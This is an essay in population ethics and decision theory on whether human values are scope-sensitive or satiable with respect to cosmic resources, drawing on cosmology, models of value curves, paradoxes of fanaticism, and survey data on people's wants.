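# Do human values need the cosmos? Scope-sensitive and resource-satiable values, and what follows for alignment and compromise

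## The question and the resources at stake

People disagree about how much of the universe a good future needs. In one possible future, humanity ends poverty and war and fills the solar system with long, happy lives, but never uses any other star. Ruth thinks humanity has then achieved almost everything worth achieving, while Tom thinks it has achieved almost nothing, because billions of galaxies that could have held equally good lives stay empty forever. Even if they agree on every fact and on what makes a single life go well, they disagree about how the value of a future depends on the quantity of good things in it.

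Tom's value is scope-sensitive, which means it keeps rising substantially as more resources are used well. In the pure case it rises in proportion to them, so twice the resources make a future twice as good. Ruth's value is resource-satiable, meaning a tiny part of cosmic resources can realise it almost fully. Cosmic resources are the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Values can respond to resources in other ways, and one person can hold both kinds, for example by wanting a good life for her family and also as many good lives as possible.

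Whether a value is scope-sensitive or resource-satiable does not depend on whether it is moral or selfish. Someone who wants every child on Earth to be safe has a moral value that a single planet can satisfy. A tyrant who wants as many statues of himself as the available matter allows has a contemptible value that is scope-sensitive.

A satiable value is also different from scope insensitivity, the psychological failure to register numbers. A donor who offers the same sum to save two thousand birds as to save two hundred thousand, and is uncomfortable when she sees her two answers side by side, has made a mistake by her own standards. Ruth, by contrast, may know how many galaxies there are and still stand by her verdict. But some people who sound like Ruth may be failing to picture the numbers. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) raise this worry in *No Easy Eutopia* about how people imagine ideal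 societies, and judging how far it applies requires survey evidence.

### How far a civilisation could reach

Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies within reach at 20 billion. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that our reach is limited because nothing travels faster than light and the expansion of space is accelerating. Gravity holds together our own small cluster, the Local Group of 55 galaxies, but the distances to galaxies outside it are growing. On the standard model of cosmology, these distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. A light signal that leaves Earth today will therefore pass fewer and fewer galaxies as time goes on, and it will never get past those that are now 16.5 billion light years away.

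Ord calls everything inside that distance the affectable universe. Its edge is the event horizon, which the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), like Ord, places at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how far expansion has stretched a galaxy's light). The observable universe extends much further, to 46.4 billion light years, so humanity could ever affect less than 5% of its galaxies. To count the galaxies in the affectable universe, Ord multiplies its volume by an estimate of galaxy density. He gets about 17.5 billion and rounds up to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. These galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

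These figures describe what light could reach. Spacecraft are slower, and because volume grows with the cube of distance, a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated the reach of particular probe designs in *Eternity in six hours* and got much lower numbers than Ord's cube rule gives.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies reached, Armstrong and Sandberg | Galaxies reached, Ord's 20 billion scaled by the cube of speed |
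|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 2.5 billion |
| 80% | 762 million | 10 billion |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | 19 billion |

Two assumptions explain most of the gap. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, about 170 billion in the observable universe, while Ord counts 400 billion. They also assume that each probe coasts after launch, so the expansion of space slows it relative to the galaxies it passes. Ord's rule applies to a craft that maintains its speed, either by continuous thrust or by stopping along the way to accelerate again. For a probe launched at half the speed of light, coasting roughly halves the distance covered, which cuts the reachable volume by a factor of about eight.

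Energy seems to be a smaller obstacle than one would expect. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a civilisation that dismantles Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, then launches self-replicating probes at every galaxy in range. With a payload of 30 grams per probe, the most energy-intensive of their designs needs about six hours of the Sun's output. With a payload of 500 tonnes, it needs about 11,400 years of output, which is still short on a cosmic timescale. None of this technology exists, and the calculation shows only that known physics appears to permit it. What a civilisation could do on arrival is much less certain. According to Ord, dark matter and thin intergalactic gas make up 98% of all matter, and nobody has much idea how to use either.

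Ord's limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. In 2025, results from the galaxy survey DESI cast some doubt on this. According to *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025), the survey's distance measurements, combined with data on the afterglow of the Big Bang, depart from the standard model by about three standard deviations if dark energy is allowed to vary in a simple way over time. Physicists usually require five before announcing a discovery. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, describes the mismatch within the standard model as mild and calculates how precisely astronomers must calibrate their supernova data to support claims that dark energy varies.

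Much of this picture would survive a revision of the standard cosmological model. Ord works with a parameter w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which the standard model fixes at −1. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. Outside that range the future looks very different, and without acceleration there is no event horizon. DESI's results matter a great deal to Tom, whose estimate of what humanity could achieve rises and falls with the number of galaxies, but little to Ruth.

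### Measuring value by gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill make loose judgments like "almost everything" and "almost nothing" comparable by asking about gambles. They assign a value of 0 to extinction and 1 to a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A person then chooses between a guarantee of the future under discussion and a lottery that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The lottery is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so the value of the guaranteed future to her is the probability at which she is indifferent between the two.

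Ruth might want a 95% chance of the best feasible future before she would stake the solar system on it, which would mean she values the solar system at 95% of that future. If Tom's value is strictly proportional to resources, an ideal society that fills the Milky Way and goes no further is worth one 20-billionth of the best feasible future to him, and one around a single average star is worth about one part in 10²² (taking the middle of Ord's range). He would stake the solar system on a minuscule chance of that future, even though the gamble would almost certainly kill everyone.

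On this scale, a mostly-great future has a value of at least 0.5. Common-sense utopia is Moorhouse and MacAskill's worked example of a future that most people would gladly accept. In it, about a hundred billion people are alive at any time, living on or near Earth, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Science advances, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. To illustrate how views can differ, they rate this future at 0.8 on views that put a low ceiling on value and at 0.0001 on a view with no ceiling. The second number is only a stand-in for "very small", and a strictly proportional view would put it many orders of magnitude lower. Common-sense utopia is therefore a mostly-great future on the first rating but falls far short of one on the second.

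The scale works only for someone who can rank any two prospects and whose rankings obey the axioms of expected utility theory (for example, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C). It also does not account for her reasons for turning down a gamble. Suppose Ruth refuses only because she cannot stomach staking everyone's life on a lottery. The method still assigns a high value to the solar-system future, because it defines value as whatever makes sense of her choices between gambles. If caution about risk and contentment with less are different attitudes, the scale does not distinguish them, so a reluctance to gamble is not proof of a satiable value.

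Each score is a share of what is feasible, so a future's score can change even if the future itself does not. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that around the 1920s cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. For someone like Tom, this discovery lowered the score of common-sense utopia by the same factor.

### From "Astronomical Waste" to "Better Futures"

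The modern form of the question goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which tried to estimate what humanity loses while the stars' energy goes unused. Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, our neighbourhood of galaxies, with roughly 10¹³ stars, and supposed that ten billion people could live around each. That makes 10²³ people at a time, and a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives for every second that settlement is delayed. If computers could run human minds, the loss would rise to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

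Bostrom concluded that the scale of these resources is a reason to prioritise safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying space settlement by a few decades loses a minute fraction of the total, whereas an existential catastrophe (one that destroys Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently cripples its potential) loses nearly all of it. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's later figures support this conclusion. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently beyond reach, but that is only one part in five billion, and the reachable volume would take 50 million years to shrink by 1%. On a linear view, where the best achievable value is proportional to resources, safety therefore matters far more than speed.

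Bostrom thought non-utilitarians could accept his conclusion too. It holds for richer ideas of the good, including friendship, character and beauty, as long as a life does not count for less because many others exist or because it comes later. Even a partial commitment to adding up value this way is enough. The conclusion applies less neatly to someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. She has to weigh speed against safety, because people alive today will die unless the technology to save them arrives in time. How much she has at stake depends on how much a person can gain from extra resources, which Bostrom left open. Extra money helps a person less once her basic needs are met, and Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people with far less. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom saw no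 clear reason why the benefits of those must diminish sharply.

Ruth also wants to avoid extinction, since she would lose 0.95 on a scale that runs to 1. She and Tom can work together on survival for a long time without noticing that they disagree about what should happen afterwards. The vocabulary has also shifted towards what happens after survival. *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, notes that writers now typically use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from failed or flawed expansion, whereas he meant the loss from delay. Large stakes do not guarantee, however, that anyone today can influence the outcome. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, assumed that wellbeing simply adds up and found that the case for focusing on the far future may still depend on tiny probabilities of enormous gains.

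*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) introduces an essay series about the flaws that a future could have even if humanity survives. MacAskill supposes, close to his own estimates, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that a surviving future would on average be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk to survival would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. This ratio depends heavily on the 10% figure. Someone with Ruth's values might use 90% instead if she expects something like common-sense utopia, and then removing the risk would add 18% while perfecting the future would add only 8%. MacAskill's case for working on the quality of the future is therefore strong only for people who think that a pleasant and abundant future would probably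 miss most of what matters.

MacAskill does not assume that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. A reader who doubts that they do can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences she would have after an ideal process of reflection. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed a similar idea in 2004. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, where their wishes agree. Such an AI would have to act on whichever kind of value it found. If people's wishes resemble Ruth's, it should make Earth and its surroundings safe, and it has little reason to accept even a slight extra danger to them for the sake of distant galaxies. If they resemble Tom's, nearly everything it should achieve lies outside the solar system, and wasting a galaxy ten billion light years away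 is as bad as wasting our own.

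## Working out how a value responds to more resources

Ruth scores a happy solar system at 95% of the best feasible future, and Tom scores it at almost nothing. Each score is one point on a curve that relates resources to value, and we need the whole curve to predict what each of them would accept in other cases. To find it, we choose a unit of resources, write value as a function of the number of units, find where the function levels off, and test the result with gambles.

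### Choosing a unit and a curve

The unit of resources should be large enough to contain a full example of what the person values. A star system works for most purposes, since common-sense utopia fits around one star. Let *r* be the number of star systems that a civilisation uses well, and *R* the number it could reach. With 100 billion star systems in each of 20 billion galaxies, *R* is 2 × 10²¹, towards the low end of Ord's range.

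The function should give the most value that *r* star systems could produce, as judged by the person herself. It should also describe what she values for its own sake. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that most familiar goods have diminishing returns because each extra unit is less useful for some further purpose. A second kitchen does little for a family that already has one, but this is no evidence that a second happy family matters less than the first. Returns can also rise for practical reasons, since a larger civilisation gains more from specialisation and trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that these effects even out at very large scales.

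Three functions cover the main cases (ln is the natural logarithm):

- Linear: *v* = *r*/*R*. Every star system adds the same amount.
- Logarithmic: *v* = ln(1 + *r*)/ln(1 + *R*). Once *r* is large, every doubling adds the same amount, about 1.4% of the total.
- Bounded: *v* = *r*/(*r* + 1). Value never exceeds 1, and the first star system already provides half of it.

All three give 0 for extinction and either 1 or slightly less for using all reachable resources. They count only good things, so evaluating a future that also contains suffering requires another rule for weighing the bad against the good. Someone who holds both satiable and scope-sensitive values needs a curve for each.

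| View | Solar system | Milky Way | Everything reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 in 10²² | 5 in 100 billion | 100% |
| Logarithmic | 1.4% | 52% | 100% |
| Bounded | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The logarithmic score for the Milky Way, for example, is ln(10¹¹)/ln(2 × 10²¹), or 25.3/49.0.

A curve could also get steeper, if a whole were worth more than the sum of its parts. If value rose with the square of *r*, someone certain of half the cosmos would give it up for anything better than a 25% chance of all of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views very implausible, partly because anyone who held them would accept a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly faster. Linear views have a structural advantage over all others because, at large scales, they are the only views on which one can work out what a region contributes without knowing what is happening in other regions.

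### Testing the curve with gambles

Each score in the table is also a probability. Someone who holds that view would give up the sure thing for a gamble with that chance of winning the whole cosmos and extinction otherwise. On the logarithmic view, she would give up the solar system for a 2% chance of the cosmos and a 98% chance that everyone dies. On the bounded view, she would want better than even odds, and if she already had the Milky Way, she would not accept a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction to gain the other 20 billion galaxies.

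The logarithmic view gives small futures less value than someone might expect if they chose it as a compromise between Ruth and Tom. It puts an ideal solar system at 1.4%.

Nobody has reliable intuitions about chances like 5 in 10²², so it helps to add a gamble with ordinary numbers. Suppose you can have either the solar system for certain or a one-in-five chance of ten star systems, with extinction otherwise. On the linear view, the gamble is better because it is worth two star systems on average. On the logarithmic view, ten star systems are worth about 3.5 times as much as one, so the gamble is worth only 0.7 times as much as the certain option. On the bounded view, the gamble is worth 18% of the maximum possible value, and the certain option is worth 50%. If someone prefers the solar system here, and her preference really is about value, then her value is not linear at this scale.

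Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish what someone should hope for from what she may choose. This suggests that we can set aside a mere reluctance to gamble with lives by asking her which prospect she would hope for if nobody were choosing and the outcome depended on chance alone.

### Finding the saturation point

Identifying a saturation point requires a convention for when "almost nothing" is left to gain. If the convention is 99% of the achievable value, the bounded view saturates at 99 star systems. The linear view reaches that level only with 99% of the cosmos and the logarithmic view with 61%, so neither has a saturation point in any useful sense. The logarithmic view does reach half its value with 45 billion star systems, fewer than the Milky Way contains, but the last tenth of its value requires more than 99% of all resources.

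The 1 in *r*/(*r* + 1) and ln(1 + *r*) is easy to overlook, but it makes one unit the scale at which returns start to fall, so the choice of unit changes the answer. If *r* counts galaxies and the formulas stay the same, the solar system's bounded score drops from 50% to 1 in 100 billion and the Milky Way's logarithmic score drops from 52% to 3%, while the linear scores don't change.

The bounded form is safer to write as *r*/(*r* + *k*), where *k* is the number of star systems needed to reach half the maximum. One gamble is then enough to estimate *k*. If the solar system scores *v*, then *k* = (1 − *v*)/*v*. Ruth's 95% gives a *k* of about 0.05, so she reaches 99% with about five star systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative score of 0.8 for common-sense utopia gives a *k* of 0.25.

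A single gamble is not enough to determine the shape of the curve, however. The function 1 − 2⁻ʳ also gives the solar system a score of 50%, but it reaches 99% with seven star systems instead of the 99 needed on the first curve. To tell the two apart, one can ask what chance of getting the whole cosmos the person would want in exchange for ten star systems. The answer is 91% on the first curve and 99.9% on the second.

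### What the ceiling applies to

So far this section has applied the bounded view as if only humanity's star systems mattered. But the universe may contain many other civilisations, and someone who cares impartially about how good things are would presumably count them too. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, a bounded view will behave like a linear one.

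The algebra is short. Let *W* be the value that exists elsewhere, measured in star systems, so that the value of the universe is (*W* + *r*)/(*W* + *r* + *k*). Humanity's contribution is this value minus what the universe would be worth without humanity:

(*W* + *r*)/(*W* + *r* + *k*) − *W*/(*W* + *k*) = *kr* / [(*W* + *k*)(*W* + *r* + *k*)]

Dividing this by the contribution humanity would make with everything it could reach gives the score on the usual scale:

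score = (*r*/*R*) × (*W* + *R* + *k*)/(*W* + *r* + *k*)

If nobody else exists, *W* is 0 and the formula gives the original bounded curve. If *W* is much larger than *R*, the second fraction is close to 1 for every possible *r*, so the score is about *r*/*R*. With *k* at 1 and a thousand other civilisations each filling a region as large as humanity's, the solar system's score falls from 50% to 5 in 10²². Other civilisations have the same effect as adding *W* to *k*, so even a hundred flourishing star systems elsewhere would lower the solar system's score to about 1%.

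Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, proved related results for theories that compare populations. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks populations by their average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people with a welfare of 1, and a choice between raising them all to 2 and adding new people at 1.5. The average view prefers raising the existing people, however many others could be added, because adding people at 1.5 can never bring the average up to 2. Now suppose there are also 10¹⁵ beings elsewhere with a welfare of 0, whom the choice does not affect. Raising the ten billion brings the overall average to 0.00002, while adding a trillion people brings it to 0.0015, so the average view now strongly prefers adding people.

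Tarsney and Thomas show that the same happens to "variable value" views, on which each extra life adds less value and the total approaches a ceiling. With a large enough unaffected population in the background, these views rank options by adding up how far each person's welfare is above or below the background average. The size needed depends on the options. They estimate conservatively that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, or the equivalent of 2.3 × 10¹³ humans after adjusting for brain cells and lifespan. Both figures are far larger than the number of people alive today, but a hundred billion people at a time would produce 10¹⁸ century-long lives in a billion years around a single star. Earth's past population is therefore too small to make a bounded view linear across the whole cosmic range, and only the populations of other civilisations could be large enough.

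The first of two gaps in Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument is that it depends on the shape of the curve. They point out that a smooth concave curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, but how short depends on how sharply it bends. The curve 1 − 2⁻ʳ bends equally sharply relative to its slope at every point, so the terms containing *W* cancel out and the solar system scores 50% however many civilisations there are.

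The second gap concerns uncertainty. Suppose someone with the *r*/(*r* + 1) curve is 99% confident that a thousand civilisations fill regions as large as humanity's, and gives a 1% chance that humanity is alone. If the universe is crowded, humanity could add less than one part in 10²⁷ to the total even by filling everything within reach. If humanity is alone, it could take the total from 0 to almost 1. Nearly everything at stake for her is therefore in the 1% case. The solar system scores 50% in that case, so she should score it at roughly 50% overall. To behave like Tom, she would have to be almost completely certain that the universe is crowded. Moorhouse and MacAskill define their scale from a standpoint much better informed than ours, which might provide that certainty, but nobody making decisions now has it.

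A different problem arises if the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many good lives. Its total is then infinite whatever humanity does, so the formula can't distinguish one human future from another. Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, suggests that theories of choice can handle such cases by working directly with the differences between acts.

### The cost of counting only humanity's difference

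Ruth could instead apply the ceiling to the difference humanity makes. Other civilisations then no longer affect the calculation, so her view stays satiable however many there are. But she will sometimes choose an option that is plainly worse for the universe as a whole.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an example, adapted here to star systems. A fair coin decides whether another civilisation flourishes in ten star systems (heads) or none (tails). Humanity can choose option A, which adds ten star systems either way, or option B, which adds none on heads and 21 on tails.

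| Flourishing star systems in total | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option A leads to 10 or 20 flourishing star systems with equal probability, and option B leads to 10 or 21. B therefore stochastically dominates A, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a better chance of reaching some. But suppose Ruth applies *r*/(*r* + 1) to humanity's own contribution. A is certain to add 10 star systems, so it is worth 10/11, or 91% of the maximum. B is equally likely to add nothing or 21, so it is worth only 48%. Ruth picks A, and she would still pick it if B could add 21 billion star systems instead of 21.

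The problem gets worse when several agents reason this way. In another of their examples, two people each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project adds 1.9 star systems, while the risky one is equally likely to add 4 or nothing. The outcomes are linked so that if both take the risk, exactly one succeeds. On the *r*/(*r* + 1) curve, the safe project scores 66% and the risky one 40% on average, so both people play safe and add 3.8 star systems between them, although they would have been certain to add 4 if both had taken the risk.

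Tarsney and Thomas show that agents with the same values can end up working against each other if each tries to avoid these results by counting only what it can still affect. In their example, both agents want the highest average welfare among the people they can still affect. The first agent creates either a person with a welfare of 0, who dies before the second agent acts, or a person at −1, who lives on. The second agent then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If nobody else is alive, the second agent prefers the one person at 6, but if the person at −1 is alive, three people at 5 give a better average. The first agent wants the three people, so it creates the person at −1. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5 to this outcome.

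Defenders of a difference-making ceiling can point out that Greaves and colleagues conclude only that such preferences are not purely benevolent, and leave room for other motives, including the wish for a meaningful life. Ruth might add that she never claimed to want as much good as possible in the universe. If she cares about humanity's descendants in particular, as a parent cares about her own children, the other civilisation's ten star systems do not belong in her table and B no longer dominates. This position seems coherent, but it gives up impartiality. Ruth has to accept that equally happy lives elsewhere do not count towards her value, and many people who find common-sense utopia nearly ideal may not want to accept that.

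Another response is to reject the principle. *Arguments for utilitarianism are impossibility arguments under unbounded prospects*, an essay on the EA Forum, says in its discussion that stochastic dominance is hard to give up, but that aversion to risk in one's own impact is a plausible reason to do so. *Better difference-making views*, another post there, considers repairs, one of which is to sort each option's possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 21. A now adds 10 and 10 while B adds 10 and 11, so B wins, as it should. The post also considers no longer comparing every option with doing nothing, but most ways of doing this make the choice between two options depend on whether a third is available.

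### Why put a ceiling on value at all

Fanaticism is the main reason not to side with Tom, though doing so may seem simpler given these difficulties. On a linear view, a tiny chance of an enormous good is better than the certainty of a very good outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On a linear view, the gamble is vastly more valuable.

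Tom could still keep his curve, because a theory of value doesn't by itself settle what to choose. He could hold that the gamble is more valuable but that taking it is impermissible, or he could adopt a decision rule that ignores very small probabilities. He could also adopt the rule that Tarsney (2018) proposes in *Exceeding Expectations*, which is based on stochastic dominance instead of expected value. Tarsney argues that, for someone already uncertain enough about how good the world is, this rule captures most of what is plausible in expected-value reasoning while avoiding most of its pitfalls.

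Unbounded value also leads to paradox. The best-known case is the St Petersburg game, and the discussion of the EA Forum essay (then titled *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining*) includes a version about lifespans. For each positive whole number *n*, a person has a 1/2ⁿ chance of living 2ⁿ years. Each of these infinitely many possibilities adds one year to her expected lifespan, so the expectation is infinite. If value is linear in years, she should prefer this lottery to any fixed, finite lifespan. Yet she is certain to live for only a finite time, so every possible outcome is worth infinitely less than the lottery's expected value.

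If the prizes are star systems instead of years, the *r*/(*r* + 1) curve gives the lottery a score of 76%, the same as about 3.2 star systems for certain. A logarithmic curve also gives it a finite value, but the paradox returns if the prizes grow faster. With a 1/2ⁿ chance of 2 to the power 2ⁿ star systems, each possibility again adds about the same amount, and the sum is infinite. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside unbounded views with diminishing returns partly because these views have most of the drawbacks of bounded views and are still open to fanaticism.

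Tom can reply that no real lottery offers unlimited prizes. If nobody can win more than the reachable universe, the lottery is worth only about 72 star systems to him. But if he allows even a tiny chance that physics permits unlimited prizes, the lottery's expected value is infinite again.

A ceiling has drawbacks too. Someone with the *r*/(*r* + 1) curve who already has 99 star systems would refuse a gamble with a 98.9% chance of winning the entire reachable universe and a 1.1% chance of extinction, because the risk of extinction outweighs everything she could gain. Many people would find this as strange as Tom's willingness to gamble, and choosing between the two views partly means deciding which result is easier to accept.

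Anyone who accepts a ceiling still has to decide how high it should be. MacAskill, with Moorhouse, argues that a ceiling drawn from common sense must be low by cosmic standards. People find bounded views attractive largely because common-sense utopia seems close to as good as a future could be, which implies that a single solar system can provide most of the achievable value. A much higher ceiling would contradict the intuition that motivated it. Even the weaker judgment that the 0.001% gamble is a bad one implies that the solar system is worth more than 0.001% of the maximum, so *k* must be below about 100,000 star systems, a millionth of the Milky Way.

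The objection is that someone might want a ceiling to avoid the St Petersburg paradox, rather than to match common sense. Avoiding the paradox requires value to be bounded, but doesn't determine where the bound lies. If *k* were a thousand times *R*, value would still be bounded and the lottery's value finite, but the solar system would score about 5 in 10²², just as on the linear view. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that such a view is possible, but consider it poorly motivated because it clashes with intuitions about common-sense utopia. That won't persuade someone who distrusts those intuitions and wants a ceiling only to escape the paradoxes. She can agree with Ruth that value has a limit and still side with Tom in every choice about the reachable universe.

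## Finding out what people value now

There is very little direct evidence on whether most people are closer to Ruth or to Tom. Researchers have asked people how much money they want, what they would pay to save birds, which of two populations is better, and how bad human extinction would be. None of these studies asked anyone to compare a flourishing solar system with a flourishing universe.

The indirect evidence is easy to misread. Someone whose answer barely changes when the amount at stake grows a hundredfold may have a satiable value like Ruth's, but they may also be scope insensitive or lack money to give.

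### What people want for themselves

Economists often assume that people have unlimited wants and limited means, as the psychologist Paul Bain (2022) notes in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* To test this assumption, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people in 42 community samples how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life (*Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*). Respondents could ignore the practical difficulty of getting the money. In their CUSP article *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain and Bongiorno report that the options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion. The top amount would have made someone the richest person in the world at the time.

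Fewer than a quarter chose $100 billion. In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough, and in some countries $1 million or less. The share who wanted as much as they could get ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. These people tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. A country's level of economic development made no difference.

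CUSP reports that some economists accused Bain and Bongiorno of overlooking existing evidence, pointing to papers by Richard Easterlin and colleagues that used a large American study from 1975 to 1991. On this view, people never run out of wants, because new ones replace those they satisfy. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno reply that the earlier papers relied on highly selective subsets of the data, and they analyse the full set of 11,865 people. Part of the disagreement is about what "unlimited" means. Someone can sincerely name $10 million as enough today and still want more once she has it, and a one-time survey can't detect this.

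The study avoids one of the usual problems, since nobody had to give anything up to get the money. But the answers depend on what money can buy now. Bostrom pointed out that future technology might turn resources into much longer lives, whereas $10 million does not currently buy an extra century of life. The top of the scale is also hard to interpret. People who chose $100 billion may have wanted to give most of it away, as some billionaires do, and even that sum is minute compared with the resources of a single star. The safest reading is that most people can imagine a fortune beyond which more money would do little for them.

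Even if we took every answer at face value, we could not infer how people think about the good of the world. Suppose Tom needs $10 million for his own ideal life and thinks that everyone else's life matters as much as his. Providing the same for all eight billion people alive today would take $80 quadrillion. If he also thinks it is good to create more happy people, no sum is large enough. In general, if a full life takes *c* units of resources, *r* units can support *r*/*c* full lives, so their total value is proportional to *r* however modest each life is.

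The inference also fails in the opposite direction. Someone may want $100 billion for herself and not care whether there is life in other galaxies.

### What people would pay to save birds

The best-known evidence about wants for the world comes from a study that Exxon commissioned after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Exxon expected the authorities to price the damage by contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for something that no market sells, and it hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. The survey described ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States that kill migrating waterfowl, and asked what people would pay for rules requiring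 covers on the ponds. Each person read one of three versions, which differed only in the number of birds the covers would save.

| Birds saved each year | Answers analysed | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

A hundredfold increase in birds raised the mean payment by 10%, and the differences between the versions were not statistically significant. In a second experiment by the same team, with 1,607 people, respondents who named their own figure offered more on average to limit damage from small oil spills than from all oil spills, including small ones.

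Tight budgets could explain part of the result. Someone who pays $80 for 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 for 200,000 to keep her payments proportional, and few people can afford that. But she could have kept them proportional by starting lower, with 80 cents for 2,000 birds and $80 for 200,000. The answers don't seem to reflect a considered satiable value either. A person who cares only about the survival of the species might reasonably ignore losses too small to threaten it, but then she should pay very little in all three versions. The most likely explanation is that people responded to the idea of birds dying in oil and gave the number little thought. Each person saw only one number, so nobody had the chance to notice that she would have given the same answer for a hundred times as many birds. Desvousges and colleagues say that their study does not determine the cause.

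The dollar amounts also depend on how the question is asked. In the oil-spill experiment, 34% of respondents agreed to pay $1,000 when the questionnaire proposed that sum, but only 3% offered $1,000 or more when they had to name a figure themselves. Exxon also had an interest in showing that the method fails, although Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, writes in a later foreword that the company did not influence the choice of topics or how the studies were run.

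Later work gives a more mixed picture. Critics of contingent valuation had claimed that, apart from studies by Exxon's researchers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, few tests had compared separate groups of people who saw different amounts. In response, *Contingent Valuation Surveys* reported more than 30 such tests. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked what people would pay to prevent oil spills of four different sizes in Arctic Norway. Their baseline analysis did not clearly show whether people would pay more to prevent larger spills.

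We would learn little about Ruth and Tom even from a clear success in such a test. A survey passes if people will pay more for a larger benefit and the difference is statistically significant. With a large enough sample, an increase from $80 to $100 for a hundred times as many birds would pass. We would expect some increase whether people's values are linear, logarithmic or bounded, so the test can't distinguish between them.

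People respond to numbers when they see them side by side. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) describes a survey about a coastguard who can reach either a lifeboat with one person or a lifeboat with five. Of 109 members of the public, 107 chose to save the five, and the other two chose to toss a coin. This makes it implausible that people are indifferent to numbers in general, although Ruth would also save the five.

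### Which of two populations is better

Surveys on population ethics ask people to compare whole worlds, with no money involved. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. People preferred populations with higher total welfare, but also those with higher average welfare. They cared enough about the average to think it better to add suffering people to a miserable world, provided the newcomers were slightly less miserable than the rest. Prompting people to reflect strengthened their preference for the higher total.

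Concern for average welfare is resource-satiable, because once everyone is as happy as possible, adding another galaxy of equally happy people doesn't change the average. Concern for total welfare has no such limit unless something else imposes one. Many people may therefore hold both a satiable value and a scope-sensitive value, and the weight they give to each matters. Suppose someone measures both on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives half the weight to average welfare and half to total welfare, which rises in proportion to resources. An ideal solar system would achieve the best possible average but almost none of the possible total, so it would score about 50%. If the average had 90% of the weight, the same solar system would score about 90%. The experiments show that people have both concerns but don't measure how much weight they give to each.

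A study by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, comes closest to the disagreement between Ruth and Tom. Participants ranked six populations, with ties allowed. Each population had either "10 billion" or "many more" people, living bad, good or excellent lives. When lives were excellent, only 46% ranked the larger population above the smaller one.

Tom would have to be among the 46%, so if people understood the question as intended, fewer than half of that sample could share his view. This is only an upper limit, because the 46% would also include anyone who saw any added value in a population above ten billion, even if they thought the larger population only slightly better. Some participants may not have understood the question as intended. "Many more" could mean twelve billion or a trillion, and some people may have pictured a crowded Earth, even though the description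 said that the lives were excellent.

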